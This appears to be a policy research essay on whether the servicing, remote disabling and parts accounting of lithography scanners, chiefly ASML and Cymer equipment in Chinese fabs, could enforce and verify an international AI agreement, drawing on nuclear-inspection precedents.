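ChinaTalk raises the possibility of using an RSLaser light source in an ASML scanner but names no fab that has done it. The laser would also have to work with ASML's software, and its light could be good enough for coarse layers before it was good enough for critical ones. Even so, anyone estimating how long Chinese fabs could hold out should watch for an ASML scanner running on an RSLaser light source in volume production.

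### Chinese immersion scanners

China has announced domestic immersion scanners before. In 2023, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) said it had built one for 28-nanometre chips, the SSA800-10W. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* calls it crude compared with ASML's machines. In 2025, SMIC began testing another 28-nanometre scanner, made by Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei. SMIC was using multiple patterning to make 7-nanometre-class chips with it, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025). In theory, the scanner could go as far as 5 nanometres, with much lower yields.

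China seems to have started producing its own immersion deep ultraviolet scanners in 2026. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report, names the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in August 2023 that has taken in teams from both SMEE and Yuliangsheng. The company reportedly plans to make about five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The first customers are SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

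Gilli and colleagues dispute that this is mass production. They consider the scanner still in development, since five machines are going to several customers. Reuters' source also expected more testing and said the machine was far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JPMorgan said a fab needs good yield, alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers, and that a handful of machines doesn't show the scanner can deliver this.

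Even if Aishengna's scanners were as good as ASML's, the company would need more than eight years to replace half of China's fleet of 343 at 20 a year. If its scanners did half as much useful work as ASML's, it would need 17 years. But China could protect its production of AI chips much sooner, because a year's output of 20 scanners as good as ASML's would be nearly three times the seven in the calculation above.

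SMEE says that more than 90% of the key components in its own scanners for making chips on wafers are Chinese, and that these machines are moving into volume production (DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026)). If that is right, a foreign cutoff would do them limited harm, though it could do much more if the remaining components include the lenses or the laser. A fab also needs other equipment, and in November 2025 McGuire estimated that a fab using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing more advanced than 90-nanometre chips, a generation first sold in 2004.

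### Forecasts for immersion and EUV

Forecasts of when China will have enough good immersion scanners differ by about a decade. Analysts at the bank UBS expect high-volume manufacturing in two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. A month before the news about Aishengna, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s (ChinaTechNews, *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'*, 2026). James forecasts that the first viable Chinese scanner able to make 7-nanometre chips will arrive in 2038.

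The dates differ partly because they rest on different definitions of success. A company can make many scanners for 28-nanometre chips years before it makes one that prints 7-nanometre chips at a reasonable cost. Aishengna's progress makes the later dates look less likely for the simpler machines, but it is much weaker evidence about the advanced machines that matter for AI.

China is further from making its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that it had built a prototype, reportedly with help from former ASML engineers who studied parts from older machines. CNAS said at the time that the prototype would not be commercially viable before 2030, and UBS expects no viable Chinese alternative to ASML's EUV scanners within a decade. UBS compared patents for light sources and lasers, and found China's about as mature as ASML's were 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines.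 Patents are an imperfect guide, since a secretive state programme may not publish its best work and a company can patent things it can't yet manufacture.

The prototype would therefore do little to help a Chinese fab in the first years of a cutoff, but Chinese-made immersion scanners could help. In the model with λ = 2 and three repairs from each retired scanner, a full cutoff beginning in mid-2027 would leave half the fleet working near the end of 2029. UBS forecasts high-volume Chinese production of immersion scanners between about 2028 and 2031, so replacements might arrive just as the shortage became serious. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, Chinese fabs would have to rely on their existing scanners for about another five years.

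## Can a toolmaker switch a machine off from a distance?

A shortage of parts would probably take more than a year to disable half of a fleet of scanners, while a remote shutdown could take minutes. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could shut down its EUV machines remotely, but the report gave almost no technical detail and was about protecting a friendly customer from an invader.

### What Bloomberg reported in 2024

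The claim first appeared on 21 May 2024 in Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* and rests on at least four unnamed people. According to the full text, which TechCentral also carried, two said that US officials had privately raised the danger of a Chinese attack with Dutch and Taiwanese officials. Two others said that the Dutch government had met ASML to discuss the threat, and that ASML had reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely. The Netherlands had also run simulations of an invasion.

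The sources said that EUV machines need regular servicing and updates, and that "as part of that" ASML could force a shutoff that would act as a kill switch. They did not explain whether ASML would send a command to a running machine or hide the shutdown in an update that someone had to install. They also did not say whether the shutoff would work on a disconnected machine, or whether the new owner could undo it.

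Other outlets suggested different mechanisms. *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024) describes a software update that ASML would apply during maintenance, but adds that it isn't clear how ASML could disable equipment in a Taiwanese factory. TNW's *Chip wars* (2024) speculates that the millions of lines of code in ASML's scanners might include a kill switch, and concludes that it's uncertain whether ASML has this power. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment to Bloomberg.

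The evidence about TSMC is even weaker. Bloomberg's opening sentence says both companies have ways to disable the machines, but the only support for the claim about TSMC is a remark by its chairman, Mark Liu, to CNN: "If there is a military invasion you will render TSMC factory non-operable." Liu explained in the same interview that the factory depends on a constant connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and software diagnosis. He was describing a factory that would stop working without its suppliers, even if no one could switch off its machines remotely.

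### What ASML and the Dutch government have said since

In 2026, when US officials suspected that an EUV machine had reached China, ASML circulated a paper in Washington stating that 314 EUV machines were in use worldwide and 26 had been decommissioned, none of them in China. According to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), the paper also stated that ASML could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across the fleet. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had told TechCrunch in May that the company knew where every EUV machine was, in an interview reproduced in AIChief's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet*.

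ASML also argued that nobody could easily move a 180-tonne machine unnoticed, or run one without ASML's knowledge, because the machine needs constant servicing (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

The published accounts of ASML's defence mention tracking and maintenance, but no ability to turn off a stolen machine. This is only weak evidence that ASML lacks this ability, since the company might prefer not to advertise it. An alarm can alert ASML when a machine goes offline, but it doesn't let ASML stop or otherwise control the machine.

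The Dutch government has added little. In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament in July that the cabinet would not publicly discuss its contacts with individual companies. The questions were about the alleged machine in China, so he had no reason to mention remote disabling.

### The link between ASML and a fab

ASML has a remote connection to its customers' machines. In the talk *A World-Wide-Secure-Web*, ASML systems engineer Gerhardt (2025) explains that the company has used a network called secureWISE since 2005 and that the network supports all of ASML's machines. ASML's engineers can use it to download data and watch a machine's screen, but they can take over the controls only "upon operator approval". They can also send "authorized commands", though Gerhardt's slides don't list the commands or identify who authorises them. An ASML job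 advertisement, *Customer Connectivity Architect*, mentions "remote machine management" and the delivery of software updates over the company's customer connections.

The network passes through a server at the fab. According to PDF Solutions' *secureWISE balancing security and access in semiconductor manufacturing*, this server checks each user's identity and permissions, logs what they do, and scans files, including software updates on their way to a machine, for viruses.

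The basic equipment for a remote stop exists, but an unwilling fab could block it fairly easily. Its operators could refuse approval, its network staff could withdraw ASML's permissions, or someone could unplug the cable. The fab would lose remote diagnosis, but the scanner's control software runs on site and would presumably keep working.

Stopping the machines during an invasion of Taiwan would be much easier than stopping them to enforce an AI agreement, because TSMC would want the stop to succeed. Under some service contracts, customers such as TSMC do routine maintenance themselves and have access to their machines' systems. TSMC could therefore approve a command from ASML, or shut the machines down itself, if it acted before the invader took over the building. Enforcing an AI agreement would require stopping a fab whose owner wanted to keep it running, and Bloomberg's report is poor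 evidence that ASML could do that.

### Four ways to stop a machine

Discussions of a "kill switch" often conflate an instant stop, withheld updates, an expiring licence and failure from lack of maintenance. These four differ most in how much the fab has to cooperate.

| Method | What it needs | When it takes effect | How an unwilling fab could resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant remote stop | A working link and a command the machine will accept | Within minutes | Disconnect the machine |
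| Refusal of software updates | A toolmaker that withholds them, and machines that accept no one else's | When the fab meets a fault or wants to make something new | Keep the old version or write its own software |
| Expiry of a time-limited licence | A lock already in the machine, and renewals that only the toolmaker can issue | On the expiry date | Remove the lock or deceive its clock |
| Failure without maintenance | Withdrawal of engineers and parts | Gradually, probably over a year or more | Stockpile parts and hire other engineers |

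The toolmaker's control over updates and renewals depends on digital signatures. The toolmaker signs each file with a secret key, and the machine uses a matching public key to check that the file is genuine and unaltered. A fab can read the public key but can't use it to forge a signature. To make the machine accept its own files, the fab would have to steal the secret key or change the machine so that it no longer checked signatures.

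Refusing updates is the simplest measure and the least dramatic. It needs no hidden function, and governments already license some of the software.

A time-limited licence works even if someone unplugs the network cable, because the machine stops unless it receives permission to continue. The renewal could arrive over the network or on a storage device brought by an engineer. Many companies already sell software this way, including chip design software. There is no public evidence that ASML's scanners have such a lock.

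Shorter licences let a government stop the machines sooner. If a licence lasts L days and the government stops renewing it at a random moment, the machine will run for another L/2 days on average, and L days at most. If all the machines had 90-day licences with the same expiry date, the whole fleet would stop after 45 days on average. In the spare-parts model, with two failures a year of parts that can't be replaced, losing half the fleet takes 1.3 years.

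Shorter licences stop a machine sooner if they aren't renewed, but they leave less time to fix an honest mistake. ASML puts the cost of a stopped scanner at thousands of euros a minute. At €2,000 a minute for each scanner, a fab with 20 scanners would lose about €58 million if a renewal arrived a day late.

A fab might also try to set the machine's clock back. The toolmaker could make this harder by licensing a number of exposures instead of a number of days. A licence for 100,000 exposures would last about a month on an immersion scanner making 1.2 million exposures a year, which is half its theoretical limit.

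The greater difficulty is installing the lock. China's fabs already own hundreds of immersion scanners and have no reason to accept an update that adds an expiry date. A toolmaker could make the update a condition of further servicing, but then the pressure would come from the fabs' ordinary dependence on its parts and engineers. The lock would be much easier to put into new machines.

Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines would "quickly" stop without ASML's spare parts, but did not say how many days that would take. An occupier could not easily rely on ASML's staff in China to keep the machines running either. Fouquet says the company has kept those staff away from EUV documents and training since the restrictions began.

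### Stolen tractors and stranded trains

Manufacturers' locks have already stopped expensive machines in other industries. In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine. CNN reported that some ended up in Chechnya, more than 700 miles away, where the thieves could not start the harvesters because the dealer had locked them remotely. The dealer had also tracked the journey by GPS.

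The lock kept the thieves from using the machines immediately, but they may have bypassed it later. CNN's source believed the thieves had found advisers in Russia who were trying to do so, and noted that they could still sell the harvesters for parts. That August a security researcher known as Sick Codes showed at the DEF CON hacking conference that someone with physical access to a John Deere console could take full control of its software.

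The case of the Polish train maker Newag is closer to a dispute between a toolmaker and a fab, because the trains' owner had bought them legally and wanted someone else to service them. In 2022 an independent workshop, SPS, overhauled several Newag trains for a regional railway in Lower Silesia. Afterwards the trains would not move, although their computers showed no fault. SPS hired three members of the hacking group Dragon Sector, who copied the trains' software and worked out what it did.

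The hackers reported finding code that disabled a train if it stood still for long enough at coordinates matching the workshops of Newag's competitors. Other conditions involved dates and replacement parts. The hackers got the trains running within months, and found that pressing certain controls in the driver's cab could undo some of the locks. Newag denied putting such code in its trains, accused the hackers of endangering safety, and sued them and SPS.

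Three people defeated the locks on the trains without the manufacturer's help. A Chinese fab could put far more engineers on the problem, and its government would protect them from lawsuits. Scanner software is much more complicated, but the engineers would need to understand only enough of it to find the check and disable it without disrupting the software that keeps the machine accurate.

A toolmaker could make a lock harder to remove by keeping an essential calculation on its own computers, such as part of the daily correction for drift. But then the fab would depend on a foreign network connection for every wafer, and few customers would buy such a machine if they had another choice.

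### The risks of building a stop function

A function that stops every scanner at once would be valuable to criminals and hostile governments as well as to inspectors. More than 100 equipment vendors use the secureWISE network to connect to and control machines in over 190 fabs, according to PDF Solutions, which announced a deal to buy secureWISE. Semiconductor Engineering's *Addressing Semiconductor Cybersecurity Challenges through Robust Industry Standards and Globally Secure Frameworks* argues that one shared, audited network is safer than a separate connection for every supplier. A shared network may be safer against everyday attacks, but the rare attack that succeeds would do more damage.

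TSMC experienced a milder version of this in August 2018, when a virus entered its network through the software of a newly installed machine. It spread to several plants in Taiwan, and recovery took about three days. TSMC initially estimated the damage at 3% of its revenue for the quarter. That virus was not designed to stop lithography scanners. An attacker with a stolen signing key could do more harm, because the machines would accept the attacker's commands as genuine.

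Buyers may also look for other suppliers as soon as they suspect a stop function, whether or not one exists. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged remote-shutdown features in one of its AI chips. Nvidia denied this, but Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying the chip. ASML would risk less with its EUV customers because they have no other supplier, but Chinese buyers of etching and deposition machines increasingly do.

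It is also hard to show that a stop function works. It can't deter anyone if it is kept secret, but engineers at the fab could learn what to look for from a public demonstration. Even if ASML stopped ten machines in ten attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, or about 80 of the 314 EUV machines. This assumes that the command fails independently on each machine, but if a fab disconnected its whole network, the command would fail on all of its machines.

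### Sharing control among several states

China would be very unlikely to accept a stop function that the United States or the Netherlands could use alone. One safeguard is to make the command work only if several governments sign it. Suppose five states each hold a key and any three can stop a machine. If an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing each key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing at least three is about 0.1%. The chance would be higher if all five states stored their keys on the same kind of device.

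An expiring licence changes the arithmetic, because the states sign to keep the machine running. If four of the five must approve each renewal, any two can stop the fab by not signing. If only two must approve, four have to refuse to stop it. An agreement would need to set this threshold carefully, since a rule that protects a fab from one hostile government could also let one friendly government keep it open after a breach.

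The parties could add a notice period to give a fab time to appeal and to finish wafers already in production. They could also limit each order to named machines and let engineers from every party inspect the code. Each measure would make accidents and abuse less likely, but a notice period would make a remote stop slower, and speed is what makes it attractive.

Shared keys would not stop a fab from disconnecting the cable. But if ASML can detect a lost connection as reliably as it claims, the parties could at least require the fab to explain the interruption and admit inspectors.

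## What could service visits and parts orders reveal about a fab's output?

Toolmakers already receive data from a fab through the same connection that might carry a stop command, and they use it to predict faults and calculate bills. Inspectors could also use this data to check how much the fab produces. Parts orders, returns of worn parts and engineers' visits leave further records that the fab doesn't control.

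### What toolmakers already record

ASML monitors its scanners around the clock. Gerhardt describes automatic downloads on a fixed schedule, and his slides show machine data growing threefold over ten years. ASML hasn't published a list of what the logs contain, but they evidently include wafer counts. ASML slides hosted by EUV Litho (2023) show that one EUV scanner exposed more than 500,000 wafers in 2020, 15 did in 2021 and 51 did in 2022, and ASML would have needed a yearly total for each machine to work this out.

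Under Cymer's main service contract, a fab pays according to the number of pulses its lasers fire. Each invoice is a record of laser use that both companies have a financial reason to get right. Cymer's *Form 10-K* for 2012 says that the per-pulse fee covers replacement parts, on-site engineers and continuous monitoring. Contracts and service agreements brought in $325 million that year, compared with $47 million for parts and refurbishment that customers paid for separately. Hewett reported in *Cymer firms up extreme UV commitment* (2010) that more than half of Cymer's active lasers were already under the pulse-based contract. No public figures show how many Chinese fabs have such contracts today.

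Some of the data is much more detailed than an invoice. EEJournal (2015) describes Cymer software that records the laser's performance for each exposure field, the patch of a wafer that the scanner prints in one go.

| Record | What inspectors could learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Machine logs | Exposures, running hours, faults | Machines off the network, altered logs |
| Laser invoices | Pulses fired | Lasers from another supplier |
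| Upgrade records | Increases in speed or accuracy | Upgrades by independent engineers |
| Parts orders and returns | Roughly how much the machines have run | Stockpiles and unofficial parts |
| Site visits | Number of machines, new production lines | Buildings the engineers never enter |

Upgrade records matter because a fab can raise its output without buying a machine. In 2025 ASML finished upgrades that brought some EUV scanners already in fabs up to their full speed of 220 wafers an hour. An inspector who only counted scanners would have missed the increase.

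A request for repairs can also expose misuse. TrendForce relayed an unconfirmed story that Chinese engineers dismantled a DUV scanner, and that ASML found out when they asked it for help. But an owner who could repair the damage alone would have no reason to call, so repair requests would expose only owners who need the toolmaker's help.

### Where the machines are

An agreement that limited chip production would need a list of the machines that can make chips. ASML says it has such a list for EUV machines. Fouquet says in *US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China* that every machine is either with a monitored customer or has been dismantled and returned to the company.

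The June 2026 dispute over a suspected EUV scanner in China tested whether a government would accept such a list. ASML pointed to its count of working and retired machines, but US officials said they had information that the company had exported related equipment, including systems for transporting EUV machines. ASML denied this, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that the officials would not release their evidence because it was sensitive.

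ASML had the best records available, but they didn't settle the argument. ASML had an obvious interest in the answer, and as far as is publicly known, neither side showed its evidence to a neutral body. The data link also doesn't help with the 26 retired machines, because a scanner sends no data when it is switched off, so someone would have to inspect what is left of them.

ASML's list of DUV immersion scanners is probably less complete, because owners resell these machines and independent firms take them apart. Scanners made by Chinese companies won't be on it.

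### From laser chambers to wafers

Suppose inspectors can't see a fab's logs, or don't trust them. They could still estimate its output from the number of laser chambers it wears out. The calculation has four steps, in which a "pass" means one trip of a wafer through the scanner:

1. Cymer's immersion laser fires up to 6,000 pulses a second. If it fires for half the time while the scanner is processing wafers, it averages 3,000.
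2. A scanner that handles 275 wafers an hour spends about 13 seconds on each, so a pass uses about 39,000 pulses.
3. A chamber that lasts 40 billion pulses therefore covers about a million passes.
4. If each finished wafer needs 35 immersion passes, the chamber covers about 29,000 wafers.

As a formula, the number of finished wafers per chamber is

W = L × R / (3,600 × f × d × n)

where L is the chamber's life in pulses, R is the scanner's speed in wafers per hour, f is the laser's maximum pulse rate per second, d is the share of the time it fires during processing, and n is the number of passes per finished wafer.

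The pulse rate comes from Cymer's annual report and the chamber life from its 2017 announcement. The speed and number of passes are illustrative but reasonable. At 275 wafers an hour, a scanner that never stopped would make 2.4 million passes a year, which matches Fedasiuk and Torres's theoretical limit. The 35 passes are close to the 36 critical exposures in the earlier example of a 7-nanometre chip.

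The weakest input is d. Cymer's earlier service interval, 30 billion pulses in seven to eight months, averages about 1,500 pulses a second, or a quarter of the laser's maximum rate. That rate fits the estimate if the scanner was processing wafers only half the time. But if the scanner was almost never idle, the laser must have fired for only a quarter of the processing time. A pass would then use about 20,000 pulses, so each chamber would last for twice as many wafers.

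The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their original values.

| Input | Original value | Range | Wafers per chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber life (L) | 40 billion pulses | 30–48 billion | 21,800–34,900 |
| Share of time firing (d) | 50% | 60–25% | 24,300–58,200 |
| Scanner speed (R) | 275 an hour | 200–300 | 21,200–31,700 |
| Passes per wafer (n) | 35 | 48–24 | 21,200–42,400 |

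Cymer's *Argon Fluoride Light Source* (2020) reports that a newer laser can run for a year between scheduled maintenance. The upper figure for chamber life assumes that this laser also fires 4 billion pulses a month. A chamber would cover about 9,600 wafers if every input were at its least favourable value, and about 111,000 if every input were at its most favourable. All four inputs are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, a more realistic range is about 17,000 to 62,000 wafers, which is still too wide to be much use.

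Inspectors could narrow it by calibrating the estimate at each fab. They could watch a scanner for a few days, count pulses and wafers, and check the production plan for each type of chip. Suppose this reduced the error to 5% for chamber life, 10% for pulses per pass and 10% for passes per wafer. If these errors are independent, the combined error is

√(0.05² + 0.10² + 0.10²) = 15%,

so a chamber would cover 24,700 to 33,500 wafers.

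That would be enough to catch a large discrepancy. By this estimate, a fab with ten immersion scanners that uses up 12 chambers in a year has made about 349,000 wafers, and at least 297,000 if the estimate is 15% too high. If the fab declared only 240,000, inspectors would have good reason to ask about the rest. It might have an innocent explanation, such as a batch of faulty chambers or many wafers that it had to print twice.

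The method is far too coarse to find a small amount of AI chip production hidden in a whole country's output. China's roughly 343 immersion scanners would use about 410 chambers a year at the same rate, so a 15% error would be about 60 chambers. The roughly 80,000 wafers needed for Huawei's 2026 target would use three chambers at 35 passes per wafer, or eight if immersion scanners did all of the roughly 100 exposures each wafer needs.

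Longer-lasting parts also delay the evidence. Cymer's *Form 10-K* for 2009 estimated that a busy laser would need up to four new chambers a year. At that rate, a fab that secretly increased production might have had to order extra chambers within months. If chambers last a year, the extra orders could come long after the chips were finished.

### How a fab could hide production

A fab with spare chambers can make wafers without ordering parts, so its orders would understate its output. Eight undeclared chambers would be enough for Huawei's entire target. While a fab is building up such a stock, its orders make it appear to produce more than it does. Chinese fabs have been buying extra parts for years, so inspectors would need to count the stock on the first day of an agreement.

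Inspectors could check a fab's parts orders against its worn parts. Cymer has charged less for a new chamber if the customer returns the old one, so a fab loses money by keeping it. Some of Cymer's warranties also depend on how much a part has been used, which gives the company a reason to record the use of individual parts. If a fab starts the year with four spare chambers, receives 12 and ends with six, it should have used 10. If it returned only eight worn ones, inspectors could ask to see the other two.

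A fab could also run a chamber beyond its rated life. Running a 40-billion-pulse chamber for 50 billion pulses would let the fab expose about 7,000 more wafers, but would risk poorer light and an unplanned stop. Or the fab could buy parts elsewhere. Cymer's records don't include lasers from Gigaphoton, so inspectors would need data from both companies. Neither company would know about parts bought from a Chinese supplier such as RSLaser or stripped from a scanner abroad.

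Consumables such as laser gas provide another way to estimate output. According to Silicon Semiconductor, Cymer's XLR lasers need a gas refill every 2 billion pulses, so a chamber that lasts 40 billion pulses should need about 20 refills. Cymer has since introduced a system designed to make the gas last twice as long, so inspectors would need to know which version a fab uses. The gases are also hard to trace because many companies sell them.

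Photoresist is more promising, because every pass uses some and a fab can't store it for many years. At 2 millilitres a coat, a million passes would use 2,000 litres. Chinese fabs still import nearly all of their immersion photoresist, so customs records should show most of what they use. A fab with a hidden stock of chambers would still have to explain why it was buying so much photoresist. This check will become less reliable if Chinese suppliers learn to make comparable photoresist.

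### Which chips the fab is making

Service and parts records don't show which chip design a fab is printing, since AI processors and phone chips wear out a laser equally. The size of the exposure field doesn't help much either, because the same area can hold one large AI die or several small phone chips. A toolmaker's engineer might guess from the process settings that a fab was making advanced chips, but would have trouble telling what they were for.

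Photomasks could fill much of this gap. Each design needs its own set of masks, and a fab normally uses each mask once per wafer. If the scanner's log records which mask it used for each pass, inspectors could count the wafers of a design by counting the passes with one mask from its set, without guessing the number of passes per wafer. If the fab had several copies of that mask, they could add up the counts. But the fab could put a different mask under a declared label, so someone would have to compare the masks with the declared designs. Inspectors also couldn't rely on outside mask shops for the records, because some chipmakers make their own masks.

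Counts of memory and packaging would give an upper limit on the number of AI processors produced. If a type of processor needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory and its maker can obtain 8 million stacks in a year, it can finish at most a million processors. The limit fails if the maker has a stockpile of memory or switches to an ordinary kind, though switching would make the processor slower for many AI tasks.

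Taking samples from the production line would provide the most direct evidence. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could examine chips partway through production to check that they contain any features the agreement requires. The same samples could show whether a design is a banned one. If a share q of the wafers carries a banned design, the chance of finding at least one in m random samples is

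1 − (1 − q)^m.

If 5% of a fab's wafers are banned, inspectors who sample 59 wafers have a 95% chance of finding at least one banned wafer. If 1% are banned, they need to sample 299 for the same chance. The inspectors must be able to choose from every wafer in the fab, because these odds don't hold if the banned wafers are in another building.

Wasil and colleagues also propose using a fab's floor area or number of lithography machines to estimate the maximum number of chips it could make. This needs no data from the toolmaker, but the maximum can be well above actual output. Ten lithography machines running at their theoretical maximum could process about 690,000 wafers a year if each wafer needed 35 passes, twice the estimate for the fab in the earlier example. Servicing data would show how much of that capacity the fab had used.

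### What nuclear inspectors learned

Nuclear inspectors have checked this kind of bookkeeping for decades. States declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors regularly verify the accounts by measuring material, checking the layout of facilities and watching them with cameras (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). At each site, they add deliveries to the opening stock, then subtract shipments and the closing stock. Anything left over is material unaccounted for.

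At a large plant, even a small percentage error in measurement leaves a lot of material unaccounted for. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it with an error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors therefore use seals and cameras as well as the accounts. An agreement that used parts orders to estimate chip output would have a worse version of this problem, because plutonium goes into the weapon itself, while a laser chamber is only used to make chips, and the number of chips made per chamber depends on what the fab prints.

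Physical samples can also expose false accounts. North Korea told the agency in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, but the agency's analysis of samples indicated that North Korea had done so several times.

The worst failures happened at places that weren't in the accounts. Baker found that the early inspection system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Governments then strengthened the system and made it much easier for inspectors to investigate suspicious places. The strongest version has had no known major failure, though it depends partly on tips from national intelligence agencies.

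The chip equivalent of a secret nuclear site would be a fab with Chinese-made scanners, Chinese parts and no foreign engineers. Servicing data could provide clues to such a fab, like scanners that dropped off the network or more photoresist than the declared fabs needed, but it could not show that none existed.

Baker lists procurement monitoring among the methods that can reach beyond declared sites. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to buy certain nuclear and dual-use goods only through a channel in which other governments could review each purchase. Any purchase outside such a channel is suspicious, even if nobody knows what the goods are for. Under a similar rule for laser chambers and scanner parts, inspectors would not have to prove that a smuggled part was used to make AI chips.

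Smugglers can evade procurement monitoring for years. The Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan ran a network that had uranium centrifuge parts made in Malaysia and shipped to Libya through Dubai. Intelligence agencies penetrated the network, and Western governments then exposed the trade in 2003 by intercepting a ship. Customs records would work better for scanner parts, because these parts have far fewer makers and buyers. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports that far exceed what declared facilities need. They also point to Blue Lantern, a US programme that checks arms exports before and after shipment to make sure the goods reach the stated user.

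### Trade secrets

A fab's logs are commercially valuable. A competitor could use them to work out how busy the fab is, and perhaps how well its newest process is working. Investors would also pay for early warning of a fall in production. ASML already holds such data on competing fabs, so chipmakers trust a supplier with some of their secrets, but they would have much less reason to trust a foreign government.

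Baker notes that states have disclosed very sensitive facts when they wanted an agreement enough. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Chip inspectors would need less disclosure than that if they asked only for totals. A laser that makes 1.2 million wafer passes a year prints about 120 million exposure fields, assuming a hundred per wafer. An inspector checking total output could use one pulse count every three months instead of data on each field.

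Companies already publish some information in aggregate. In 2011 Cymer told investors that "gross pulse utilization" had remained high (Laser Focus World, *Cymer 1Q11 revenues up 36% over 1Q10*, 2011). This described how heavily chipmakers as a whole were using its lasers without identifying any of them. But totals are harder to check than detailed logs, so inspectors would need the right to examine a random sample of the underlying data.

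Toolmakers have secrets to protect too. A former ASML employee in China stole technical information from a system where the company stores details of its machines, according to the South China Morning Post's *ASML stolen data came from chip machine repository*. The case of the Russian engineer jailed in the Netherlands was similar. An inspection body that collected data from ASML, Cymer and their customers in one place would be an even more attractive target.

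### The engineers' position

ASML's local engineers in China could face prosecution there if they told a foreign inspector how many wafers a fab was making. In 2023, China widened its legal definition of espionage to include more kinds of documents and data related to national security. That March, the police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five Chinese employees. The authorities held the employees for about two years and fined the firm about $1.5 million for conducting surveys without approval.

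Fabs would also treat engineers differently if they thought the engineers were inspectors. They might limit visits to a single room, keep engineers away from the production schedule or wait longer to report faults. An engineer who depends on the fab's trust would be under pressure to overlook a discrepancy. The toolmaker would have a similar conflict of interest, since it could lose a large customer by reporting a breach.

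It would be safer to keep reporting separate from repairs. The toolmaker's head office could send agreed totals to inspectors, with the fab's knowledge, while the engineers carried on repairing machines. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many claims, including those about chip production. If inspectors interviewed all the staff at a fab on a regular schedule, an engineer who had reported something would be harder to identify. Interviews would be of little use if employees feared punishment for speaking honestly, so the fab's government would have to protect them.

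Secret use of servicing data could wreck an agreement. In the 1990s the United Nations commission UNSCOM searched Iraq for banned weapons. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi officials. The inspectors had left a month earlier, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq never let UNSCOM return. UN weapons inspections didn't resume there until November 2002, under a new organisation.

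A fab's operators could react the same way if they suspected the repair crew of spying. They could disconnect the scanners, send the engineers home and buy from suppliers that report to nobody. Governments would then lose the servicing data and much of their ability to threaten a service cutoff.

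## What role could servicing play in an AI agreement?

An agreement could remove the need for secrecy by setting out in advance what a fab must disclose and what servicing it gets in return. But the main published proposals give servicing no role of its own. They concentrate on finished chips, sales of new machines and inspections of fabs.

### What the proposals do with chipmaking equipment

Scher and Thiergart consider fab inspections highly feasible and think they would need less than a year of preparation. Inspectors would install cameras, interview staff, audit inventories and check whether the fab's actual capacity matches the declared capacity. Scher and Thiergart rate tracking what goes into a fab, from raw materials to clean-room components and EUV machines, as moderately feasible and expect it to take one to three years to set up.

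Scher and Thiergart put more weight on following the chips themselves. Fewer than 20 fabs make the newest AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the fab and follow it to a data centre. Searching for hidden data centres would be less reliable, because the world has tens of thousands of data centres and developers may learn to train one AI model across several small ones. They deal only with verification, so they don't discuss how to stop a fab that breaks the rules.

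*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty that includes enforcement. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, and would at first be the council's only members. Under Article VI, a technical body would coordinate the monitoring of AI chip production and its "key inputs". Any fab that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the council could cap total production.

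The draft is stricter about equipment than about chips. Members could normally buy AI chips from each other, but the council would have to unanimously approve every transfer of AI chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues give a good reason for this. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, whereas a country that built up its chip factories and then left the agreement could keep making chips for much longer.

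But Chinese fabs already own hundreds of immersion scanners, so a rule about transfers would come too late for those machines. The fabs still need spare parts and repairs from abroad. The draft leaves its full list of equipment to an annex, where negotiators could add spare parts. A repair visit transfers no equipment, so it would need a separate clause.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, come closest to using servicing. They propose an international register of critical goods in three tiers:

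- machines and design tools, such as EUV scanners, inspection machines, Zeiss lenses, Cymer lasers and chip design software
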